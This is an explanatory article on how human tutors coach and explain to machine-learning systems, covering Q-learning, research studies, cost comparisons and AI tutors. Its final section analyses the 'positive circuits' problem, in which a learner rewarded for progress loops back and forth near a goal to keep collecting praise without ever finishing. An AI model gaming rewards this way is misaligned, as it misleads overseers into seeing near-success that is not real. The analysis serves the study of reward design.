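# Coaching and explanation in machine learning: how a human tutor can help a system learn, and which systems gain most

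## What coaching and explanation are, and where the idea of tutoring machines comes from

Coaching and explanation are two ways for a person (the tutor) to help a machine-learning system (the learner) while it learns. The tutor coaches during practice by telling the learner what to do next or how good its last action was. An explanation gives the learner the reason an action or answer is right or wrong, so that it can apply that reason to new cases. In unassisted learning, the learner works only from data or the results of its own attempts. The idea of tutoring machines goes back to the 1950s, and people can now test it with robots that take spoken corrections and language models that take written ones.

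### One toy box, two sessions

Thomaz and Breazeal (2007), in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, had a robot, Leonardo, learn about the same toy box twice, once alone and once with a human partner. Leonardo had four actions: press, slide left, slide right and flip its hand. Pressing switched the box between green and red. Sliding right opened the lid only when the box was green, and sliding left closed it only when the box was red. Leonardo started with no knowledge of how the box worked, and had to learn how to open it, close it, turn it green and turn it red.

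Working alone, Leonardo found and practised all four over about fifty actions. But each skill worked only for the spot where the box happened to stand, and the robot had not learned that it could turn the box green whether the lid was open or shut.

In the other session, a person who had been given a short briefing occasionally suggested an action and named results worth noticing. A suggestion made Leonardo more likely to try the action. The robot created six tasks. Five came from changes caused by a suggested action, and the person had pointed out four of the six. By step 25, Leonardo had learned that it could turn the box red with the lid open or closed. The person also moved the box around, and Leonardo learned that location didn't affect turning the box red or opening it.

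Two sessions are only anecdotal evidence, and the partner also moved the box, which is a different kind of help from coaching. A follow-up with non-expert volunteers, Breazeal and Thomaz's *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration*, found that human guidance led to a more focused and efficient set of tasks, while exploring alone led to a broader set.

Nobody explained anything to Leonardo. An explanation would have been, for example, "the lid didn't open because the box was red", which applies wherever the box is. Leonardo could not have used that sentence because its speech system handled only a limited grammar.

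### Three kinds of training

In supervised learning, the learner receives many labelled examples, each pairing a situation with the right response, such as a photograph with the word "cat". It adjusts its internal numbers until its own responses match the labels. The hope is that it will generalise, meaning that it will perform well on cases that differ from the training examples.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right response. The learner finds itself in some state, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number for how good the outcome was. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. One common way to build a policy is to estimate a Q-value for every pair of state and action: the total reward to expect after taking that action there, with later rewards counting for less. The learner then mostly takes the action with the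 highest Q-value, and occasionally a random one so that it keeps exploring. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the standard update, known as Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learner took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how heavily future reward counts.

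In a simplified version of Leonardo's box, which is red and closed, opening the lid gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. All Q-values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The learner happens to press and then slide right, and the lid opens. The slide's Q-value rises to 0.5. The press stays at 0, although the lid would not have opened without it. The press's Q-value rises only on the next successful attempt, to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Credit moves back one step per attempt. This is very slow if a task takes a hundred steps and gives a reward only at the end, and until the first success there is no credit to move. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and they use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps caused the result.

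A tutor can influence the terms in this formula by adding to $r$, choosing $a$, starting the learner in a useful $s$, or filling in some of the Q-values beforehand.

A language model's policy is its rule for picking the next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides the training of these models into three stages. Pre-training teaches the model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a specialist field, such as code or a company's internal documents. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a maths problem.

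Post-training uses both of the older kinds of learning. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, or internal numbers, of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers from elsewhere, often from a stronger model, which makes it a form of distillation. The drawback is that the model practises in situations the teacher gets into, which may not be the ones its own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts but gives it little information. In Thinking Machines' example, a model that wrongly answers "21" learns to avoid that attempt, but it does not learn whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error.

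People can also change what a language model does without training it, by putting information into its prompt. This is called in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a comment that corrects one answer may have no effect on the next conversation.

In *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink point out that supervised and reinforcement learning follow the same loop, in which the environment presents something, the learner responds, and the learner receives a signal. In supervised learning the signal can be the correct response, and in reinforcement learning it is a number. They define teaching broadly, as intentionally helping another system learn. A teacher with access to the loop can send back much more than a number.

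### Nine methods and one large claim

*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) is the fullest early attempt to list what a tutor can do. It starts from the observation that people raise their children, while engineers typically put a learning system straight into its final task. Its taxonomy has nine methods.

| Method | What the tutor does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Adds rewards for promising moves along the way | Points for capturing a chess piece |
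| Decomposition | Splits the task into parts for separate practice | Learning a puzzle and a route apart, then together |
| Simplification | Starts with an easy version of the whole task and makes it harder | A small grid first, then a larger one |
| Situation selection | Picks the situations the learner practises in | Drilling the positions it gets wrong |
| Teleoperation | Takes over the learner's actions for a while | A golf instructor moving a student's arms |
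| Demonstration | Performs the task for the learner to imitate | An apprentice watching a master |
| Coaching | Tells the learner what to do as the situation arises | Shouting from the touchline |
| Explanation | Tells the learner beforehand how to approach the task | A warning about enemies in a video game |
| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner | Predators taking their young on simple hunts |

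The case for all nine rests on the distinction between realised intelligence, which is how much intelligence a system shows at a given moment, and potential intelligence, which is the most it could ever show in its lifetime. A newborn child has a great deal of potential intelligence and very little realised intelligence. Good tutoring turns potential into realised intelligence as fully and as quickly as possible. So if two systems have equal potential, the tutored one should get further, and a well-tutored system might reach a given level with less potential to begin with. Bieger and colleagues conclude that one can expect "great benefits when properly applied to certain kinds of artificial systems". These systems start with little knowledge and have to learn complex tasks in complex environments. They also need a tutor who has the knowledge to pass on and knows how to teach it.

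In that form the claim is hard to refute. Nobody can observe a maximum over a lifetime, the paper leaves the measure of intelligence open, and "properly" and "certain" are vague enough to let a defender explain away counterexamples. A narrower version can be tested by giving two copies of a learner the same amount of practice, tutoring only one, and comparing them. The tutored copy might reach the same level sooner, or it might reach a level that the other never does. The small Q-learning illustrations in the 2014 paper could show only greater speed, because they measured the number of steps to perfect behaviour, which the untutored learner also reached.

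Bieger and colleagues use "coaching" to mean direct instruction in real time, such as a teacher walking a student through a maths problem step by step or a trainer instructing players from the touchline. Coaching requires a coach's active participation and some shared code for communicating, whereas a learner can imitate someone who doesn't know it is watching. In their illustration, they added one entry to the learner's state, which held the recommended action. The learner did not understand this entry at first and had to learn which action each instruction stood for. This step is much harder when the instructions are in human language.

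In the same paper, explanation is what the tutor tells the learner before practice begins. It can be a rule, such as not moving towards a nearby enemy, or an analogy that ties the new task to something familiar. Explanation requires far more of the learner than coaching does, including memory and prior knowledge, and the main difficulty is turning a sentence into something the learner can use. In Q-learning, an explanation could be modelled by filling in the starting Q-values. Bieger and colleagues chose not to run this because the results would not be interesting if the table started out almost correct.

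However, whether advice gives a reason is a better test of explanation than when it is given. "Do not move towards a nearby enemy" comes before play but gives no reason, so it is more accurately called a general instruction. Adding "because touching one ends the game" gives the learner something to apply to a hazard that the rule does not cover. An explanation in this stricter sense can come before, during or after practice.

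Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out a closely related difference in numbers. Their simulated learner picks mushrooms. Features such as colour add to or subtract from a mushroom's value, and the learner does not know by how much. A tutor looks at the first patch, which holds three mushrooms, and may send one message. It can be an instruction (take the spotted red one) or a description (blue is worth −2). The learner then chooses from $H$ patches in all, and the tutor sees only the first. The message is worth

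$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the patch in view and $U_{\text{future}}$ the expected reward in an unknown later one. When $H$ is 1 an instruction is best. It earned 1.75 on average over all 84 possible patches, the highest score anyone could get. As $H$ grows, descriptions overtake it. A learner whose only instruction was to take the spotted red mushroom has to guess in any patch without one, while a learner who knows that blue is bad can go on avoiding blue. The simulated learner understands every message perfectly, which no real one does, and the value of a feature is not quite a reason. Still, the trade-off probably carries over: instructions suit a learner under close supervision, and reasons suit one that will soon have to act alone.

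### What counts as coaching

Other researchers use "coaching" for feedback on what the learner has just done. One algorithm is called COACH, for "convergent actor-critic by humans". *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how, in COACH, a person gives positive or negative feedback to a virtual dog that is learning to reach a goal. Thinking Machines uses the word in much the same way. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning to learning chess "with no coaching", where the player gets one result per game and no hint of which moves mattered. Its remedy is a teacher who grades each move from blunder to brilliant.

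Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which is about future actions, from feedback, which is about past ones. They also document how loosely researchers use such terms. "Advice" alone has meant constraints, preferences among actions, explanations, feedback and occasionally demonstrations. When reading this literature, it is safer to check what the tutor gives the learner, and when, than to rely on the label.

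Coaching covers both senses and takes three forms. An approval signal (technically, evaluative feedback), such as a button press or the word "good", rates an action without naming a better one. An instruction names an action, either in advance or as a correction afterwards. A written comment describes in ordinary sentences what was right or wrong with an attempt, and is the natural form for a language model. Comments are also the hardest form to study, because a single comment can contain approval, instruction and explanation, making it difficult to tell which part helped.

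Demonstration differs from coaching and explanation in that the tutor has to perform the task. A tutor who gives approval signals does not even need to know how to perform it.

Labelling is closer to coaching. Bieger and colleagues regard supervised learning as essentially learning by direct instruction, which is reasonable, since both pair a situation with the right response. Coaching differs in that the help depends on what the particular learner is doing, whereas someone who labels ten thousand photographs in advance produces the same labels for any learner. DAgger, an older algorithm that Thinking Machines names as an inspiration, falls in between. The learner acts, a teacher evaluates the states it visited, and the learner then trains on the result by imitation. The format is labelling, but the help depends on the learner's own mistakes, so it seems fairer to count it as coaching.

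Some explanations go from the machine to a person rather than from a tutor to the learner. The robot Leonardo gave rudimentary ones by raising its brows when it created a new task and glancing at the person more often when its confidence in a task was low. Signals like these can help a tutor decide what to do next.

Real speech mixes these together. Suppose a kitchen robot reaches for a drawer and its owner calls out, "No, the other drawer, that one is hot." The "no" is a negative approval signal, and "the other drawer" is a corrective instruction. "That one is hot" is an explanation if the robot can use it, which the owner can test once the drawer has cooled. A robot that took in only the instruction will still avoid the drawer, while one that took in the reason will use it again and will also keep away from a hot pan.

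A robot can also follow a correction without learning anything from it. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) built a system that accepts such corrections in the middle of an action, for example "no, towards the blue marker". A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the latest phrase determines what the joystick controls, so that after "tilt down a little bit" one direction of the stick adjusts the tilt. Twelve people tried it and completed more of their tasks than with either of two comparison systems. But each correction changes the controls only for the current run. The user presses a button to discard it when it is no longer needed, and the model's weights never change. The corrections are useful, but they become coaching only if somebody saves them and trains the model on them.

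### The child machine and the advice taker

Turing (1950) came to the idea of tutoring a machine by estimating how long it would take to program one by hand. He supposed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need a very long program, which sixty people might write in fifty years if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

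Turing also saw that rewards and punishments can teach only so much. He described a machine built so that events shortly before a punishment become less likely to recur, while those shortly before a reward become more likely. He had taught such a machine a few things, by methods he admitted were unorthodox. But if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. Thinking Machines makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning for language models, where each attempt teaches a fixed number of bits, however long it is.

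Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey these orders, and after that it would need far fewer rewards and punishments. He also sketched a version with logic built in, which is close to coaching by instruction in the modern sense. When the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, the machine records that the teacher said so. From this and a stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, it derives the order as an established fact, which it is built to carry out. Turing expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, as people who fine-tune language models often are today.

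John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took up the idea that a machine could learn by being told. His paper *Programs with common sense* described such a program, called an "advice taker". According to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, the paper was presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure, which Najar and Chetouani set out in five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal form, convert that into something usable, merge it with existing knowledge, and judge whether it was any good. The third step is the awkward one because advice such as "play safe" doesn't name a card, so a card-playing program has to work out which card it implies. The first working advice-taker was a card-playing program, and its tutors had to write their advice as expressions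 in the programming language LISP.

Turing compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang use that picture to argue that a generally intelligent machine would begin as a fairly harmless baby, and that a proper education is the best hope of making it safe, since nobody can guarantee its later behaviour from the design alone. Language models don't fit the picture well, because pre-training has already filled most of the notebook by the time post-training begins. The tutor therefore has to change old habits as well as teach new ones, but can also use explanations such as "that one is hot", because the model already connects heat with burns.

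## Deciding whether a tutor is worth the cost

Whether tutoring is worth the tutor's time depends on what counts as the gain. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) reports that three minutes of human guidance saved a simulated soccer player seven hours of learning. By that measure, the tutoring was well worth the time. But the figures don't show whether the tutored player ended up any better, whether it could cope with a different opponent, or how long the researchers spent building a system that could use the guidance.

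### Six measures of the gain

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveyed methods that let a learner practise one task to get better at another. The first three rows below are measures from that survey that also suit tutoring. The other three measures matter more when the help comes from a person.

| Measure | What to compare, with and without the tutor | Where it misleads |
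|---|---|---|
| Head start | Performance before any practice on the task | Ignores how well the learner learns afterwards |
| Attempts to a set level | Tries needed to reach a chosen score | Depends on the score chosen |
| Final level | Performance once learning has levelled off | Hard to tell when that has happened |
| Generalisation | Performance on cases unlike those in practice | Depends on how unlike they are |
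| Clock time | Hours from the start of training to the chosen score | Changes with the speed of the machine |
| Tutor hours | Time the tutor spends, including preparation | Preparation is easy to leave out |

An explanation given in advance can provide a head start. Coaching mostly can't, because it begins when practice does.

Taylor and Stone also use the total reward a learner collects during training. The result then depends on how many games are counted. Suppose a tutored learner scores 90 points a game from the start, while an untutored one scores nothing for the first 100 games and 95 a game from then on. The tutored learner is ahead on total reward until game 1,900 and behind after that.

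Anyone adding up the training time has to decide whether to include the earlier training that prepares the learner. Taylor and Stone think it reasonable to leave this out when the aim is to reuse old knowledge, but consider it more appropriate to include it when a person is deliberately guiding the learner. Most of the methods they surveyed assumed a human guide, but their evaluations still left out the earlier training, so it is worth checking whether a reported speed-up includes it before relying on the result.

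A way of teaching can do better on some of these measures and worse on others. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz had 20 people teach a simulated robot what counts as a "house" by showing it pairs of coloured shapes and labelling each pair. Ten of them then received a step-by-step teaching strategy, and the other ten were told only to use as few examples and questions as possible. All 20 then taught a second symbol, an ice cream.

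| | First session, no advice | Told to be brief | Given the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per example or question | 10.4 | 11.0 | 18.1 |
| Robot's average score over the first five examples (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Expected seconds until the robot made no errors | 86 | 80 | 56 |
| Teachers whose robot ended without errors | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Teachers who ruled out every wrong definition | 40% | 20% | 30% |

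The last two rows differ because the robot answers by majority vote among the definitions it has not ruled out, and the vote can be right even when some wrong definitions remain.

People who followed the strategy took longer on each example but finished sooner overall. They made as many errors as the untrained teachers and did slightly worse at ruling out wrong definitions, although with ten people that gap is a single teacher. Practice probably doesn't explain why they got faster, since the people told to be brief had also taught once before and sped up much less. These teachers were labelling examples rather than coaching, but the same way of weighing time against results applies to coaching.

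### A task with n choices

A small calculation shows when a slow tutor can still save time. A task consists of $n$ choices with two options each, and the learner gets a reward only if every choice is right. Its only feedback is whether it got the reward.

A learner that guesses at random each time succeeds with probability $1/2^n$, so it needs $2^n$ attempts on average. For $n = 10$ that is 1,024. If it never repeats a failed guess, it needs about half as many.

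If a tutor names the first wrong choice after each failure, the learner can switch it to the only other option and leave the rest alone. About half of the original guesses are wrong, so the learner needs $n/2$ corrections on average, or $n/2 + 1$ attempts including the successful one. For $n = 10$, that is six attempts.

The difference comes from how much the learner finds out each time. One bit is the answer to one fair yes-or-no question, and the learner has ten bits to discover. At the start, a pass/fail result is almost certain to be a fail, so it carries very little:

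$$-\tfrac{1}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1}{1024} - \tfrac{1023}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1023}{1024} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

The tutor's first correction points to the first choice half the time, the second choice a quarter of the time, and so on, so it carries about 2 bits. If each correction carries 2 bits, conveying 10 bits takes five corrections. This calculation puts numbers on Turing's complaint about the child who must guess a poem.

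However, attempts can take different amounts of time. Suppose the learner makes 1,000 attempts a second on its own, while each correction takes a person 10 seconds. Then learning alone takes $2^n/1000$ seconds, and tutored learning takes about $5n$ seconds.

| Choices | Attempts alone | Time alone | Corrections | Time with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds | 8 | 80 seconds |
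| 17 | 131,072 | 131 seconds | 8.5 | 85 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes | 10 | 100 seconds |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days | 15 | 150 seconds |

With ten choices, the tutor cuts the number of attempts by more than 99% but makes the job take fifty times as long. Tutoring saves time only when there are about 17 choices or more. With 30, it cuts the job from 12 days to two and a half minutes.

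The break-even point changes little with the tutor's price. The time the machine needs to learn alone doubles with every added choice, so a tutor who is twice as slow moves the point by only one choice, to 18. If a second of the tutor's time costs a hundred times as much as a second of the machine's, tutoring becomes cheaper from 24 choices. Misjudging the length of the task therefore matters far more than misjudging the tutor's wages.

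Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze the general case, in which a solution has $L$ steps and each step has $S$ options. Their measure of difficulty is roughly how many attempts in a row can still teach the learner something new about the reward. It grows as $S^L$ if the learner hears only whether the whole solution was right, as $S \times L$ if it hears which step went wrong first, and as $L$ if it also hears what that step should have been. With ten steps and ten options, these are on the order of 10 billion, 100, and 10. A tutor who can supply the right step therefore makes learning much easier than one who can only point out the wrong one, though the difference vanishes when each step has only two options. The result assumes that the learner can tell which hypotheses fit the feedback, that the truth is among the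 hypotheses it considers, and that the feedback doesn't mislead it on average.

The n-choice example leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- The learner starts with no idea. A language model rarely does. If it gets each of ten choices right 90% of the time, it succeeds alone after about three attempts, and the tutor brings that down only to two. With a hundred such choices it would need about 38,000 attempts alone and 11 with the tutor, so skill delays the point at which a tutor pays but doesn't remove it.
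- The task gives no partial credit. If it paid a little for each right choice, the learner could test the choices one by one and finish in about $n$ attempts without anyone's help. Later sections return to tasks where learning alone wins.
- Finding the first mistake takes ten seconds however long the task is. In a long proof or a large program, finding it may be most of the work.
- The tutor is always right. A tutor who slips at random one time in ten, pointing at a choice that was fine, adds only about one correction to the five. A tutor who is firmly wrong about one early choice is much worse, because an obedient learner will nearly always be steered away from the only combination that pays.
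- Nothing carries over. The ten answers are useless for the next task, so the example gives no credit to explanations, whose main value lies in new cases.

### The 2014 experiment

Bieger and colleagues tested their nine-method taxonomy on a very simple learner, a Q-learner that kept its values in a table. It faced three tasks: finding its way across a 15-by-15 grid, solving a sliding puzzle of three by two squares, and a compound task of solving the puzzle and then crossing a smaller grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100. The learner took a random action a quarter of the time.

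Their chart shows coaching for the sliding puzzle only. The coach's recommended move was part of the learner's state, which raises the question of how well the learner can do without the coach. In the very similar set-up for demonstration, Bieger and colleagues set the tutor's inputs to zero for further training and for the evaluation, so the learner had to act without help. They also used two Q-learners that used different parts of the situation and voted on the action. A single table would have treated the same hint in two places as two unrelated events.

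Coaching and the other methods in the chart all reduced the number of training steps needed to reach perfect behaviour, and every improvement shown was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Explanation was not tested.

These results establish only that tutoring can help in at least some situations. The chart includes only positive results, and Bieger and colleagues concede that sometimes "a naive approach simply works better". They stress that theirs "is not an experimental study" and that the results don't show any method to be superior in general or always helpful. Counting steps also leaves out five of the six measures in the table above, including tutor hours, which don't apply when a program plays the tutor.

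A tutor's time may be worth more than the learner's, and no person can keep up with a simulated learner that takes thousands of steps a second. Tutoring may then reduce the number of steps but increase the clock time, as it does in the n-choice example with fewer than 17 choices.

The tutor may also teach the wrong thing. If a chess tutor gives too many points for captured pieces, the learner may pass up a winning move to keep capturing. Splitting a task into parts can cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the learner first practises a puzzle alone and receives 100 for solving it. In the full task, solving the puzzle only opens the way to a reward of 100 that comes, say, eight steps later. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Bieger and colleagues used, the last puzzle move is now worth $100 \times 0.75^8$, or about 10. All the values from the first lesson are about ten times too high, and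 the learner has to unlearn them.

### How well people teach machines

The tutor in the n-choice example always gives the most useful correction available. Real people often don't, and the "house" task shows why. A house is a pink triangle on top of a square. Each of the two pieces has a colour, a shape and a size, so there are six features, and three of them matter. The best possible teacher needs five examples:

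1. Show a house. Of all possible definitions, 64 still fit.
2. Show another house with every irrelevant feature changed at once. This leaves 8.
3. Show three things that are not houses, each differing from a house in just one feature that matters. Each one halves the number of definitions, to 4, 2 and finally 1.

A teacher helps most in the second step. A learner that generates its own queries can't safely change several features at once, because if the answer is "not a house", it can't determine which change was responsible. The teacher knows which features are irrelevant and can rule them all out at once.

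Even in a small problem, a good tutor can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) consider definitions built from six yes-or-no features. They estimate that a learner needs 96 random examples to have a 95% chance of making errors on at most a tenth of cases. A learner that chooses its own questions needs between 10 and 64 of them to learn any such definition exactly, while an ideal teacher needs at most 7 examples.

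Untrained people fall far short of this. When 24 people taught a physical robot the "house" concept, only two ever changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only six ruled out every wrong definition.

*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) repeated the test online with 160 people, who taught the learner to recognise cartoon expressions, such as an angry face, from the eyebrows and mouth. The learner answered "not sure" unless every remaining definition agreed, so it scored zero before any teaching. Half of the teachers received a plain-language version of the steps above, and the other half were offered extra pay for the best-trained learner. Of the 80 guided teachers, 41 fully taught the concept, compared with 17 of the 80 unguided ones. Seventeen guided teachers and one unguided teacher did so in the fewest possible examples. Guided sessions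 were also shorter, and the learner's average accuracy after the minimum number of examples was 0.82, compared with 0.39 for unguided teachers.

A short set of instructions for the tutor roughly doubled the accuracy, with no change to the learner. The instructions depend on the kind of learner and not on the concept, so someone has to write them only once for each kind of learner. This looks like a much better investment than paying for more hours of untrained tutoring.

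About half of the guided teachers still fell short, and most of them didn't notice. When asked about difficulties, 57 of the 80 guided teachers reported none, although only 17 had followed the steps perfectly. The most common problem was losing track of which features they had already changed. A tutor's report that a session went well is therefore weak evidence that it did.

The untrained teachers changed one feature at a time, or began with typical and easy cases. Those habits are sensible for teaching people, but they are a poor match for a learner that can compare sixteen features at once. People's habits when giving praise cause similar trouble, which the next section covers.

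Guiding the tutor doesn't always improve the final result. In another of the 2014 experiments, people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals, choosing examples from 50 photographs. Advice to show easily confused cases helped during the first few examples, but by the end the groups with and without the advice had both trained nearly perfect learners, because the set was small enough for people to show many of the photographs.

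An easier fix is to ask less of the tutor. In a 2011 experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz told ten teachers to give the first two examples from the recipe and then let the learner ask questions. All ten fully taught the concept, using close to the fewest examples possible. The teachers supplied the part only they knew, and the learner did the bookkeeping that people find hard. Cakmak and Thomaz leave open how many other problems divide so neatly between teacher and learner.

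It also helps if the tutor can see what the learner currently believes. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one condition, the character moved towards the bin it expected before the teacher's example revealed the answer. When the character started with a strong leaning towards the closest bin, seeing its guesses led people to concentrate on the outer objects, and it learned better. When it had no concept of shape, and so could not learn the second rule, people gave more examples and its final performance got worse, though they ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do. A tutor in that position should stop and send the learner back to its designers,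 but may have no way of knowing this without some view of the learner's beliefs.

### Learners that allow for a tutor

A learner can also get more out of each example by assuming that the tutor chose it for a reason. If a teacher had ten examples to pick from and chose this one, the nine rejected examples are informative too. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built this assumption into the update rule:

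$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_{\text{chosen}} - 2\beta\eta^2\left(g_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{g}\right)$$

$w$ stands for the learner's internal numbers, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $g_{\text{chosen}}$ for the change that the chosen example calls for. $\bar{g}$ is the average change over all the examples on offer, weighted by the learner's estimate of the probability that the teacher would pick each one. $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner assumes that the teacher picks helpful examples. When $\beta = 0$, the last term disappears and the learner updates on each example without accounting for the teacher's choice.

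With a program as the teacher, the teacher-aware learner did much better than an ordinary one at predicting numbers, classifying images and inferring rewards. Yuan and colleagues then tested it with human teachers. Each participant saw a five-by-five map of good, bad and neutral squares, and at each step picked the most helpful of ten arrows to show the learner. On every map, the teacher-aware learner learned more from people than the ordinary one did, but less than it learned from the program.

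The advantage disappeared when the teacher chose arrows at random, because the learner treated the random choices as deliberate. The method needs a correct model of the teacher, but the teacher doesn't have to be helpful. When Yuan and colleagues used a teacher that always picked the least helpful example, and gave the learner a negative $\beta$ to match, it still learned effectively, while the ordinary learner barely improved.

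Nobody can be sure that a human tutor is deliberately teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that when a person and a robot share the same goal, taking the person's behaviour literally is more robust to a wrong assumption about the person than treating it as deliberate teaching. The human result from Yuan and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since their participants were told to choose the most helpful arrow. It seems reasonable to use a teacher-aware learner with tutors who have been given such instructions, and to interpret everyone else's behaviour literally.

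### AI systems as substitute tutors

Human tutors in these studies were cheap. Huang and colleagues paid their online teachers $3.75 for about 15 minutes, or $15 an hour, so a ten-second correction cost about 4 cents. But sorting objects into bins takes no expertise. People who can find the first mistake in a long proof are rarer and will charge much more.

Bieger and colleagues suggested in 2014 that specialised AI systems might do the teaching instead. In the n-choice example, a machine tutor that needs a tenth of a second per correction lowers the break-even point from 17 choices to 9, so only the machine tutor would be worth using for tasks with 9 to 16 choices. With more choices than that, both save time, and the choice between them depends more on which makes fewer mistakes.

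By 2021 automated tutors were common in reinforcement learning research, often as stand-ins for people. They can run indefinitely, and one that suggests actions works with a student of any design. Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody knows when results from automated tutors, including some of their own, carry over to human ones. A method tuned on a tireless, consistent program may need changes before it works with a distracted person. The researchers also note that if the suggestions eventually stop, bad advice can't change which policy is best, although it can still slow the student's learning.

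Language models have taken the replacement of human tutors further. In Thinking Machines' 2025 method, the teacher is itself a language model and can grade every token the learner writes, which no person could do at any price. The teacher must be better than the learner at the task, so the method is most useful for bringing a smaller model up to the level of an existing one. A developer whose model is already the best at a task has no better model to use as a teacher.

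When feedback is plentiful and costs almost nothing, learning is limited by how well the learner can interpret it. Xu and colleagues tested language models on Battleship and Minesweeper, where the game environment gave feedback in words and there was no human tutor. Prompting a model repeatedly did not work reliably across their tests. Their algorithm, HELiX, has the model propose several hypotheses about the game and check them before it acts, and it did consistently better than standard step-by-step prompting.

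Neither piece of work compares an AI tutor with a human one on the same learner and budget, which is the comparison a buyer would want. Until someone makes that comparison, the main reason for caution is that a tutor may be firmly wrong about one early choice. A person passes on a mistaken belief at six corrections a minute, while a program can do so thousands of times before anyone checks. It is probably sensible to let the AI tutor give most of the corrections and use the expensive human hours to check a sample, starting with the early steps on which everything else depends.

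## Coaching by approval and disapproval

It is easy for a tutor to say "good" or "bad", but harder to decide how much the learner should count a "good". The simplest rule is to treat it as reward, so the learner adds 1 to $r$ in the Q-learning formula whenever the tutor approves. With an ordinary, well-meaning tutor, this can produce a learner that never finishes the task.

### The learner that never arrives

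Suppose a learner stands five steps from a goal that pays 10. The tutor gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight there is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 + 10 \times 0.99^4 \approx 14.5$$

The learner could also step forwards, step back, and repeat this for ever. It then collects +1 on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

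So a learner that maximises its total reward never reaches the goal. Its best plan, worth about 51.7, is to walk to the last square before the goal and go back and forth there. The learner will look to the tutor as if it has almost learned the task.

| Step towards | Step away | Discount factor | Value of going back and forth | Value of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 14.5 |
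| +1 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 25.4 | 14.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

One fix is to shorten the learner's horizon by giving less weight to future reward. In this example, the learner finishes the walk once the discount factor drops below about 0.956. The other fix is to punish steps away from the goal. If each of those steps earns −1, the rewards from a round trip roughly cancel out. Mild disapproval isn't enough, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the punishment has to reach about −0.77 before the learner will take the last step.

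In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) called this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to people's tendency to give positive reward. They concluded that learners need a short horizon when a person supplies the reward and the task ends at a goal.

### What people do when they praise

Real tutors do create these loops. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without crossing the garden. Each person saw 24 single steps and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that runs up the path and back through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

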